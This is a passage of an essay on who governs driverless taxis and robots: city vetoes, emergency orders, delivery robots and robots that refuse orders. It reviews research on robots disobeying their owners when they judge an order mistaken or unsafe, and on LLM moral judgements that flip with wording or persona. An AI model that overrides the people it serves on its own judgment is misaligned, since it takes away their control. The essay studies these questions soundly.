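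Ordinary people lack expertise on some matters, but on others they don't need it. The workshop participants could not have estimated the risk of a close pass, but non-drivers knew that they felt unsafe, and truck drivers knew what their work was like. It would be sensible for engineers to estimate how dangerous each gap is and for representatives of cyclists, van drivers and passengers to debate which gap is acceptable. PACTS's *Automated transport* describes a step in that direction, a July 2026 meeting where government, academics, industry, insurers, local authorities and road safety organisations discussed the draft principles. Road users were represented only to the extent that the safety organisations spoke for them.

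Rulemaking has been slow. Germany issued its decree in 2022, about six years after setting up its commission. Britain's Law Commissions published their joint report in January 2022, after a four-year review, and the department expects the full regulatory system to be in place in the second half of 2027. Waymo's paid rides grew roughly tenfold in little more than two of those years. But public consultation caused little of the delay. The British consultations of 2025 and 2026 were open for about 12 weeks each, or 24 weeks in more than five years. Officials spent another nine months turning the 2025 responses into a draft, which may be reasonable if they read them carefully.

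These cases show that representatives sometimes change what officials write, but none shows that participation changed how a vehicle drives. The German commission influenced a law, and the British consultations and workshops influenced a draft. The Mercedes rule comes closest, because it forbids a policy that a manufacturer had publicly described. But it was a government's response to a company's statement, and it doesn't show that any car drove differently afterwards. To find out whether participation changes driving, someone would have to measure how much room a fleet left cyclists before and after a consultation, and check that nothing else in the software had changed.

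## The power to stop or refuse a robot

A representative who fails to convince officials has to live with the rule they write, but someone with a veto can forbid what the robot does without persuading its owner. Many powers that look like vetoes only let people object. Neither San Diego's transit agency nor its city council, for example, could block Waymo's plan to run driverless taxis in the city. The agency formally protested, but California's Public Utilities Commission approved the service. In September 2026 the council passed a resolution asking the state for more local control, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026).

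A veto differs from a vote because one holder's refusal is enough to block a decision. When the 100 residents voted on the narrow street, the 25 cyclists were too few to rule out the close pass. A street safety board with a veto could rule it out whatever the other 75 wanted. But a veto can only block, so it leaves in place whatever happens without the robot. If human drivers pass cyclists more dangerously than the taxis do, a board that bans the taxis makes the street more dangerous for cyclists.

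Giving every resident a veto would lead to the stalemate that Hansson feared, so someone has to hold the power on behalf of the rest. Who that should be depends partly on how quickly the decision must be made. A city council has months to decide whether to admit driverless cars. A fire officer has minutes to clear them from a street, and a pedestrian may have seconds to get past a robot on the pavement.

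### Who can keep driverless cars out of a city

California's cities cannot approve, refuse or tailor a driverless taxi service, as Murga (2026) reported on 18 November in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission hold that power. Until April 2026, the DMV could punish a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking the company's permit. It can now also limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's November ban on Waymo driving on freeways is one such restriction.

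San Francisco has wanted a bigger role for years. In January 2023 its transportation authority asked the Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. A 2024 bill would have required local authorisation for any driverless passenger service, but it never passed the state Assembly's transportation committee (Assembly Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie sees driverless cars as good for the city's economy, but when he wanted stricter standards for them in July 2026, he had to write to the state's transportation secretary.

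Boston and New York have no driverless taxi service, but the obstacle in both places is the state. Like San Francisco, neither city has a veto. Massachusetts had no law authorising cars without human drivers when BGR's *Waymo Wants To Deploy In This State* described Waymo's plans for Boston. Boston councillors had been working towards a prohibition. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the state still did not allow the cars, although legislators were considering bills that could change that. If such a bill passes without a role for cities, Boston's opposition will have no more effect than San Diego's.

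In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a bill that would have legalised robotaxis in New York City. She said it lacked support in the legislature, according to CoMotion's *A Speed Bump for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026). By April she had also ended Waymo's testing in the city. Legislators in both states can therefore keep the cars out by doing nothing, while California's legislators would have to pass a new law to give cities the power to keep them out.

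Minneapolis came closer to blocking robotaxis itself. On 1 October its council voted 7 to 6 to require a licensed human in the driver's seat of every robotaxi, a measure that Waymo called a "de facto ban". Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council fell short of the nine votes needed to override him, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reported.

Supporters of local control can point out that a city plans its fireworks show months ahead and knows which streets will fill up. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). With a veto over those streets for one evening, San Francisco could have kept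 the cars away. Residents can also vote out a mayor who handles this badly, but not the utility commissioners, whom the governor appoints.

Companies object to having different rules in each city. Waymo said none of the 15 cities where it operated had a law like the Minneapolis ordinance, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. This objection is strong against local rules about equipment, because a company can't refit a taxi each time it crosses a city boundary, but much weaker against limits on where and when the cars drive. Driverless taxis already stay inside areas that their operators mark on a map, and removing a street from the map for an evening shouldn't be difficult.

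The more serious objection is that a veto could lead to more deaths. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, thinks safety alone is a sufficient argument, because about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The safety record so far is encouraging, though not perfect. The Assembly committee's analysis counts 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since federal reporting began in 2021, although only seven of the 218 involved serious injuries. Some admirers overstate this record. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*, wrote that people were taking huge numbers of driverless trips and "nobody is dying or getting hurt".

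One city's refusal also affects only a small share of the country's road deaths. Crashes killed 205 people in New York City in 2025, the lowest number since 1910, the journalist David Zipper said in a discussion published as Streetsblog NYC's *A Solution, But To What Problem?* (2026). If robotaxis had replaced 2 per cent of the city's driving and halved the deaths on those miles (both figures are invented), they would have saved about two people. Those lives count against waiting a year, but a city might reasonably wait anyway to prevent stalled cars from blocking ambulances. Zipper added that a company mainly interested in saving lives would start in rural areas, where many people die in single-car crashes. He may be right about the companies' motives, but they matter little to a cyclist who survives because the taxi behind her drives well.

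Delaying driverless cars harms disabled people more than most. Rachel Tanenhaus, who coordinates disability access for the city of Cambridge in Massachusetts, described the cars as a key to independence for many people whose disabilities affect their ability to drive. In CBS News' *Proposed Minneapolis ordinance would require drivers in autonomous vehicles*, Waymo said that several organisations of blind people want its service in Minneapolis. A council that excludes driverless taxis to protect pedestrians may therefore be acting against the interests of some of the pedestrians who have the most difficulty with traffic.

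Another difficulty is that a council with a veto doesn't have to separate safety from other reasons for blocking robotaxis. Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance, titled Workers Drive Minneapolis, wanted to protect immigrant drivers' jobs as well as public safety. The drivers have a serious claim, but it would be just as strong if robotaxis never endangered anyone. Cyclists might therefore lose their protection once it is no longer needed to save drivers' jobs.

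A veto over particular streets, hours and events seems easier to defend than a veto over the whole city, because local officials can apply what they know and it causes passengers little inconvenience. The council could also publish its reason and set an expiry date, so that a temporary problem doesn't lead to a permanent ban.

### Ordering cars away from an emergency

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began stopping at dark junctions and in traffic lanes. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that stalled cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

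The authority put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. The Assembly committee counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, but one car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been lower. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. In the end the mayor, who had influence that a dispatcher lacks, contacted the company's chief executive himself, but he too was making a request rather than giving an order.

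Because of earlier stoppages, California passed a law in 2024 that gives emergency services a veto over where self-driving cars can go. It took effect on 1 July 2026, a little over six months after the blackout. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a police officer, firefighter, paramedic or emergency dispatcher can send the company a message identifying an area by address, junction or coordinates. The company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The official sets how long the order lasts, based on a reasonable estimate, and can extend it. The company must comply whether or not it agrees that there is an emergency.

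Officials can also have a single car stopped or moved. The company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or send it where the official wants. Each car needs a two-way voice device for the same purpose. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it.

| What the company must do | Time allowed | From |
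|---|---|---|
| **Answer an emergency official's call** | 30 seconds | July 2026 |
| **Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area** | Two minutes after the message arrives | July 2026 |
| **Get the cars out of the area** | No fixed time in the statute | July 2026 |
| **Stop blocking first responders, or face a local penalty** | 30 minutes | July 2028 |

The two-minute rule limits how long the company may take to instruct its cars, but a car in heavy traffic may need much longer to leave. The order also does little about a car that cannot move at all, which was the main problem in the blackout. A veto normally stops a machine, but that night firefighters needed stopped cars to move. The override is therefore probably more useful than the order in such cases, as long as somebody at the scene is trained to use it.

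The veto also works only if enough people are available to respond to the cars' requests. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to the committee's analysis. If 1,000 cars needed help at once and each request took four minutes (invented figures), 70 people would take nearly an hour to handle them all. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars ran into difficulty, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

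State Senator Dave Cortese introduced a bill in 2026 that would have required one remote worker for every five passenger vehicles, or 600 for a company with 3,000 vehicles on the road. Research supported a ratio of about that size, but the committee recommended dropping the requirement. It thought that one worker might safely cover more vehicles, and that the state should first find out whether companies could meet the 30-second rule. The industry's trade association had made the same argument for waiting. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected more generally to prescribing methods instead of results. That objection to a fixed number of staff is reasonable, because a firefighter needs someone to answer, however many workers the company has. But it doesn't apply to a deadline for moving the car, which is a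 result.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of the bill that lets local authorities penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Companies will also have to provide technicians who can come to the scene, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The committee had proposed a penalty of $10,000 per car, with the time counted from when an official asks for a technician. The 30-minute threshold may be fair to a company whose technician is stuck in traffic, but a car could hold up an ambulance for 25 minutes without reaching it, and that is a long time for someone whose heart has stopped.

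Emergency orders are nevertheless the best existing example of a veto over robots. The people who give them are trained, act in public, and have little to gain from sending taxis away without cause. An unnecessary order delays some passengers and may leave one to walk the last few streets, which could be hard on someone with a disability, but a house could burn down if no one gives a necessary order. Emergencies are also common in cities, and in July 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, told operators that they should not treat emergency scenes as rare or extreme cases.

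### A robot on the kerb ramp

Members of the public have none of these powers. California's statute gives the override to police and firefighters, so if a driverless taxi blocks a cyclist's lane, she can only call someone and wait.

The problem is worse on the pavement, where delivery robots share a narrow space with people who can't easily step round them. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote in CityLab in 2019 that she was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot sitting on the kerb ramp she needed to use. The traffic lights were about to change, and she had to force her way up onto the pavement beside the robot. The university paused the trial after she complained publicly, but that was too late to help her when she was in the road.

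The robot had already stopped, and she, like the firefighters in San Francisco, needed it to move. A red stop button like those on factory machines would have been useless to her, and it could have kept the robot there until a technician arrived. A better control for a pavement robot would make it back away and leave enough room for a wheelchair to pass. One button would not be enough, because the control would also have to suit people who can't reach a low button, speak clearly or see where the robot is.

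Cities can act earlier by deciding whether such robots may use the pavement at all. In December 2017, San Francisco's supervisors limited delivery robots to a small number, for testing and only under permit. The same city couldn't refuse driverless taxis a few years later, which suggests that its power to refuse a robot depended more on who controlled the road or pavement than on how dangerous the machine was. A permit could require a clear width on every ramp and a way for pedestrians to move a robot that blocks one. A complete ban would also exclude robots that help, such as those gathering data in Hoboken to make pavements more accessible (Aued, 2026, *Tuesday’s Headlines Get Out of the Way*).

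At one stage, Cortese's bill would have made companies remove a driverless vehicle from a crosswalk, a bicycle lane or a ramp reserved for disabled people within five minutes if the vehicle could still drive. The committee considered fines after five minutes unrealistic in city traffic and recommended a penalty only for obstructing emergencies. That reasoning makes sense when a technician has to cross Los Angeles to reach the car, but less sense when the car still works and a remote worker could move it a few metres.

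### When anyone can press the button

If a wheelchair user can reach a robot's stop control, a bored teenager can too. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that putting a traffic cone on the bonnet of a driverless taxi immobilised it, which in effect gave them a stop button, and they encouraged other people to try it. Some of them were objecting to a policy that nobody had consulted them about, but each cone also left a stationary car in somebody's way.

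The harm from people abusing a public control depends on what the control does. Suppose a delivery robot meets 500 people a day and one in 10,000 misuses the control for fun (invented figures). A fleet of 1,000 robots would then have about 50 such incidents a day. If each one makes a robot move aside for a minute, the company loses less than an hour of robot time in total, which is worth accepting to keep ramps clear. If each one disables the robot until a technician comes, the company loses far more time, and 50 robots a day are left standing on pavements. A public control should therefore have a brief effect that reverses by itself.

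A taxi is different because it may have a passenger. A stranger able to stop the car from outside could trap a woman inside it at night. Police and firefighters can misuse an override too, but the company's records and their superiors make it easier to hold them responsible. The public should probably have a way to summon help quickly, and the power to stop a taxi should stay with people who can be held responsible for using it.

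Even a perfect stop control would be of little use to the cyclist on the narrow street. A company has 30 seconds to answer an emergency call. In that time a taxi at 30 km/h travels 250 metres, so it would finish passing her long before the 30 seconds were up. Suppose instead that she could stop the taxi instantly by raising her hand. If she signalled early, the taxi would stay behind her, as she wants. But once it had moved out to pass, her signal would stop it beside her and in front of the van.

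Any veto on that street has to be decided before a taxi arrives. The street safety board can forbid driverless taxis to overtake cyclists there, so the taxis would have to wait, which is the safest option under the invented injury figures. The ban works because the taxi has a safe alternative to overtaking, but it would backfire if too many impatient drivers overtook the waiting taxi.

So a veto suits choices that someone can make in advance or over several minutes, where refusing leaves people reasonably safe and the person who refuses has to answer for the consequences. Examples include closing a street to robotaxis during the fireworks, clearing them from a fire, and keeping delivery robots off a busy ramp. A veto does not suit the choice between a close pass and a wide one, because the cyclist would veto the close pass and the van driver would veto the wide one. If the taxi could not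 safely wait, neither veto would settle where it should go.

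## Letting the machine judge or refuse

A person with a veto can't step in during the few seconds a taxi takes to pass a cyclist, but the car's software can act every time. Some researchers therefore want robots to judge for themselves, and even to disobey their owners.

Suppose a man is late for work and a parked lorry is blocking his self-driving car. He orders the car to drive 30 metres along the pavement to get past. This would save him two minutes and endanger anyone walking there. Whether the car obeys depends on its design, and designs differ in how much they leave for the machine to work out.

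### Whose refusal it is

The simplest design has a fixed limit. For example, if the software rules out driving on the pavement, the car stays on the road whatever its owner wants. Whoever wrote the limit, such as a regulator or the manufacturer, made that decision, even though the car may appear to refuse. The limit has no exceptions, so the car would stay on the road even if an ambulance behind it needed room.

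Designers can allow the car some judgement within limits. For example, an invented rule might let it mount the pavement at walking pace to make way for an ambulance, as long as it detects nobody within ten metres. The car has to assess the scene, and may get it wrong, but the designers still decide which reasons justify mounting the pavement, such as making way for an ambulance but not being late for work.

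Refusing an owner's order requires no more freedom than this. Either design can produce a refusal, in which the designer's rule simply overrides the owner's wish. Pedestrians benefit if the rule protects them, but a taxi company could also make its cars refuse a passenger's request to wait behind a cyclist, because waiting costs the company money.

With open discretion, the car has only a broad aim, such as driving considerately, and a trained model works out what that requires. The car's response to the pavement order may surprise its designers. This comes closest to giving the machine a say of its own, although the designers still chose the training and decided to leave the question open. A machine built to make moral decisions for other machines would need this kind of discretion.

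### Robots that decline an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, described a robot that can turn down an order and explain why. They listed five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an order. The table applies them to the man and the lorry.

| Condition | What the robot checks | The order to mount the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Whether it knows how to do the task | It knows how to drive over a kerb. |
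| **Capacity** | Whether it is physically able to | The kerb is low enough. |
| **Priority and timing** | Whether it can do the task now | It has nothing more urgent to do. |
| **Social role** | Whether the person's role obliges it to obey | The man owns the car. A passer-by would fail this test. |
| **Permissibility** | Whether the task would break a norm | Someone on the pavement could get hurt. |

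Engineers had mostly dealt with refusals based on the first few conditions, since robots often lack the knowledge or ability to carry out an order. Briggs and Scheutz concentrated on role and permissibility, and combined them in one rule:

$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

A robot adopts a task as a goal if its role obliges it to do the task and it isn't permitted to leave the task undone. It is always permitted to leave an unsafe task undone, so it doesn't adopt unsafe tasks. A task counts as unsafe if it could possibly harm anyone, including the robot.

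Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* describes a demonstration in which a small humanoid robot called Nao sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then ordered it to walk forward, but its sonar detected the edge of the table, and it declined because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it, and the robot agreed. On the next order, it stepped off the table into the person's arms. In other demonstrations, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from someone whose role didn't authorize them to give it.

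The robot in the table-edge demonstration was protecting only itself. The rule would also cover pedestrians, but engineers would have to write a further rule for each kind of situation that could hurt one. They would also have to remove the word "possibly" and choose how much risk makes an order unsafe, because, as Goodall observed, a car that is never allowed to risk harming anyone might not leave the driveway.

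The promise to catch the robot is more worrying because the published rules include no test of whether such a promise is reliable. Accepting it was reasonable in this case, since the person was standing there and only the robot could fall. But the man in the car might also insist that the pavement is empty, and he has a reason to believe it. A car that protects pedestrians should rely on its own cameras over its owner's assurance and stay on the road if the two conflict.

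Briggs and Scheutz called their demonstrations a proof of concept and had written some of the robot's explanations by hand. Their later work gives a better example of harm to an outsider. In Briggs, Williams and colleagues' *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and it tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The robot has to recognise that his request doesn't permit it to take other people's property.

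A robot's refusal is of little use if the owner repeats the order until the robot gives in. Briggs and colleagues review experiments in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans, including a red one that it had apparently just built. The robot protested when people chose the red tower and eventually showed signs of distress, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had finished protesting. This happened with robots of different shapes and when the protests appeared as text.

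A hidden operator controlled the robot in these experiments, so they tested how people respond to a refusal, not whether a robot can refuse sensibly. The participants also had little reason to insist. Someone late for work has more reason, and can repeat an order three times in a few seconds. Protest may be enough when only soda cans are at stake, but a car should keep refusing to drive on the pavement however many times someone repeats the order.

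How a robot words its objection also matters. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos in which someone asked a robot for a hint in a board game, or asked it to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot either politely asked whether the person should be making that request or bluntly rebuked them. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. They found the polite question too mild for the wallet, although the evidence for this was weaker. An owner whose car lectured him about small matters might soon look for a way to switch its refusals off.

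### When disobedience helps the owner

A robot can also disobey its owner for the owner's good. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when this works. Their example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something. She knows what she wants, but the robot has to learn it from her orders. The value to her of an action a is

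$$R(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(a)$$

where φ(a) lists the action's features, such as minutes saved and wear on the tyres, and θ lists how much she cares about each. She tends to order the best action, but sometimes makes mistakes:

$$P(\text{she orders } a) \propto e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

The number β measures how error-prone she is. Suppose one of two options is worth 2 points more to her than the other. She orders the worse one about 27 per cent of the time if β is 2, and about 2 per cent of the time if β is 0.5.

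An obedient robot repeats all her mistakes. An inferring robot estimates θ from all the orders she has given, then takes the action that is best according to its estimate. Milli and colleagues measured the benefit as the autonomy advantage, the average extra value that she gets when the robot follows its estimate instead of her order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

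They proved that if the robot has a correct model of her and makes the best use of her orders, Δ is never negative. Such a robot will always obey her only if she never makes mistakes. If she does, the robot can gain an advantage by disobeying some orders, because one strange order after 50 consistent ones is more likely to be a slip than a change of mind. The advantage comes entirely from the orders it disobeys. The more mistakes she makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the robot also takes longer to learn from her orders because they are less informative.

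These results depend on the robot having the right list of features. When Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model in simulations, the person could end up worse off than with a robot that simply obeyed. The robot was also less obedient than it should have been.

Suppose, for example, that an owner cares about pedestrians and always tells her car to wait behind parked lorries rather than drive onto the pavement, but the car's model includes only time and tyre wear. The car may conclude from her orders that she hates wearing out her tyres. When it then reaches a lowered kerb that wouldn't harm the tyres, it will treat her order to wait as a mistake and drive onto the pavement.

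Adding irrelevant features did much less damage. The robot still gained an advantage, and it erred towards obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore preferred a model with too many features to one with too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggested a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, estimates the person's wishes from that order alone. It then checks whether acting on that estimate would have led it to do what she ordered. If the robot has the right features, the two should nearly always match. If they often don't, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and didn't hold back the others. They concluded that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

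This advice protects the owner, because the model counts only value to her. Suppose the man behind the lorry cares only about himself. Saving two minutes is worth 2 points to him and tyre wear subtracts 0.5 (invented figures), so mounting the pavement is worth 1.5. A car with a perfect model of his preferences would mount it. It might do so even if he told it to wait, because it would treat his order as a mistake. If its objective also subtracted 5 points for the risk to pedestrians, mounting the pavement would score −3.5 and the car would wait.

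The robot couldn't learn those 5 points from this man's orders, because he doesn't care about pedestrians. A designer or a legislator has to add the points, so pedestrians depend on the people who decide what the car should value. Erring on the side of obedience doesn't help pedestrians, because obeying this man puts the car on the pavement. Obedience is a cautious default only when the person giving the orders also bears the risk.

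### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Some philosophers want machines to reason about moral choices themselves. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, define an artificial moral agent as a machine that takes in information about its surroundings, makes ethical judgements, and acts on them in complex and new situations without a person's input at the time. They argue that people should continue to develop such machines responsibly.

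The philosopher James Moor proposed four levels of ethical agent. Almost any machine meets the first, which is having an ethical impact; a kettle, for example, can burn someone. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is implicitly ethical, because its behaviour is consistent with honesty although it contains no principle of honesty. An explicit ethical agent contains ethical principles and applies them to new situations. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

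Formosa and Ryan mainly defend explicit agents. One of their examples is a car that can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because it is programmed to treat maximising total happiness as right. They think someone could probably build a very simple version today, but they treat whether anyone should as a separate question.

They were replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), whose *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* argued that companies shouldn't develop these machines commercially until somebody gives good reasons for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its handlers train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. An AI system called Corti listens to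 emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator still makes the decision.

They also think that preventing harm is a matter of safety. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people. If engineers can't predict what a complex machine will do, they can restrict where it operates. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may make moves that surprise its designers, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go.

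The pavement order supports their position, because a plain limit protects pedestrians more reliably than a machine that decides each time whether its owner is late enough to justify an exception. But their comparisons fit the narrow street less well. A taxi divides danger between a cyclist and a van driver whenever it chooses a gap, which is a choice a therapy dog doesn't have to make between two residents. Restricting where the taxi operates helps only up to a point, since cyclists use most ordinary streets.

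That still doesn't show that the taxi needs to reason morally. People can decide how much room it should leave and when it should wait, and the taxi can measure the distances. The case for a moral agent is strongest where nobody could have written a suitable rule. For example, an ambulance might come up behind the taxi just as a concert ends and the crowd spills into the road.

Formosa and Ryan also answer the objection that nobody can write ethics as a program. Experts can't fully define how to play Go well either, but programs have learned to do it. This is a fair reply to the claim that such machines are impossible. But a game of Go has a winner, and a learning program has no similar result to show whether it left the cyclist the right amount of room.

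Critics also doubt that people agree enough about ethics to program it into machines. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on a lot, such as that killing for fun is wrong, and that medicine and war have widely accepted principles. These examples are sound, but they don't help much with hard choices, where reasonable people disagree.

A deeper objection is that a machine can't act for moral reasons. Moor distinguished between acting from ethics and acting according to ethics. A shopkeeper who gives the right change because she cares about honesty acts from ethics, while the cash machine only acts according to ethics. Moor thought that explicit ethical agents could count as acting from ethics, since they contain principles and use them. A critic can reply that a machine can contain a principle without caring about anyone. The pedestrian-counting car, for example, would swerve towards the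 larger group if a programmer reversed one comparison in its code.

The critic seems right that such a car has no reasons of its own, so letting it decide doesn't bring another point of view into the discussion. This needn't matter to the pedestrian as long as the car stays off the pavement, but it does after an accident, when she wants to know why it happened and who is to blame. Noel Sharkey, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, called the word "moral" a "trojan horse" in this context because it brings in human ideas that don't apply to the machine. Owners may think the car cares about them and trust it more than they should.

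### Language models on driving dilemmas

Large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, are obvious candidates for open discretion because they can respond to situations that nobody listed. Carmakers have been looking into using them in self-driving cars, according to *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025). The study tested 52 models on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine, with between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios per model.

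For each of nine factors, such as age or the number of victims, the researchers measured how strongly a model favoured one side. They then calculated how far its preferences were from those of the Moral Machine's human visitors:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here m_k is the model's preference on factor k, h_k is the human preference, and a smaller D means closer agreement. The closest model was a version of GPT-4, with a distance of 0.6, while two small Gemma 2 models were at about 2.0. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones. A model that answered at random would have no preference on any factor, which would put it at a distance of roughly 1.1 or 1.2 from the human values in the study. About half of the open-source models were therefore no closer to people than a model answering at random.

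The models also differed in how often they would spare pedestrians rather than passengers. The table shows the approximate share of cases for each model, converted from its preferences.

| Who chose | Preference for pedestrians | Pedestrians spared |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.1 | 55% |
| **GPT-4** | 0.5 | 75% |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | −0.4 | 30% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001** | −0.7 | 15% |
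| **Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002** | 0.7 | 85% |

Google's update to Gemini 1.5 Flash almost exactly reversed whom the model would save. If a fleet had relied on the model for such choices, all its cars would have switched priorities at the same time, and neither passengers nor pedestrians would have had any say.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with 75 model configurations of widely different sizes. Standard models judged 10,000 scenarios each, and models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Larger models agreed with people more, but the distance from human judgments was only about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length also agreed with people more, especially among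 small models. But a car has little time to reason, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto pointed out that the small models fast enough for driving tended to agree with people least.

Takemoto acknowledged that a model's agreement with people doesn't show that its judgement is good. The human answers came mostly from Western countries, and the models might match another region's preferences more or less closely. A model that matched those answers perfectly would also favour the young and executives, as the visitors did, and a car in Germany is not allowed to act on such preferences.

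The models may not even have stable preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study by Takemoto that used the same basic method. They gave 50,000 scenarios to LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, and got nearly identical results. But when they changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. Small changes in wording also altered the preferences of every other model they tested. The models did much better on questions that involved no dilemma.

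This is a serious objection to the method, although the detailed figures come from a small, old model. Takemoto expects larger models to agree with people more under other wordings too, but that needs testing. A car's software wouldn't choose between lettered options, but it would have to describe the street in a form the model could read. If changing the labels can reverse the answer, a small change in how the software describes a cyclist might too.

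The person giving the orders can also influence the machine's answer. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed their choices when researchers gave them a persona, and that the persona's politics had the largest effect. An owner who talks to his car about politics might unintentionally change how it treats pedestrians.

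In initial tests for *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), other models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. Oh and Demberg thought that refusing to choose between deaths was a good response in principle. That may be true for a chatbot, but a moving car will still follow some path even if its software refuses to choose one.

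Many of the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may answer differently.

### What discretion would need

If designers leave some choices to a machine, they should first set limits that it can't reinterpret. A separate part of the software could check every path a language model proposes, and reject any that goes onto the pavement when there is no emergency or puts any one person at too much risk. Nothing the owner says to the model would affect that check. The limits should also be public, so that pedestrians know what the car may do and can object.

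The car should also keep a record of its reasons. Briggs and colleagues point out that a machine that has only learned to copy human behaviour can't justify a decision by citing principles, because it never represented any. They also warn that language models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate. An explanation a model writes afterwards is therefore poor evidence of why the car acted. A better record, stored at the time, would list what the car detected, what its owner ordered, which paths it considered and which limits ruled some of them out.

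Unless the law treats the car as a person, a human being or a company has to answer for what the car does. Thoma observes that it seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices they had no part in designing. If designers build a car around their best guess of what its users value, but give the users no control, most of the responsibility arguably stays with the designers.

The man who orders his car onto the pavement has some control, so he should share the blame if it obeys and hits someone. The manufacturer should answer too, because it built a car that would carry out the order. The manufacturer should also answer for refusals that turn out badly. If the car wrongly judges the pavement too crowded and keeps an ambulance waiting behind it, the patient's family should be able to see the record of that decision and get an explanation from the company.

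## Giving the machine, or the people at risk, a material stake

A self-driving taxi company that only has to explain an accident may keep running its cars as before. If it also has to pay the injured cyclist, it has a financial reason to prevent the next injury. But the cyclist still has no say in how much room the taxis leave when they pass, and the company may decide that paying for injuries is cheaper than making its taxis wait to pass safely.

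Whoever decides how a self-driving car behaves may choose more carefully if they have something to lose, which is a reason to make them bear some of the loss. This argument applies to the company, or perhaps the machine, because a cyclist whom the car might hit already has a stake. Those who already bear the loss, such as the cyclist, have interests of their own that deserve to be counted, which is a reason to listen to them.

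That argument is incomplete, because people take most care over what they themselves stand to lose. A company that pays for injuries has a reason to avoid payments, but this protects cyclists only to the extent that injuries lead to payments and the payments match the harm.

### What an injury costs the company

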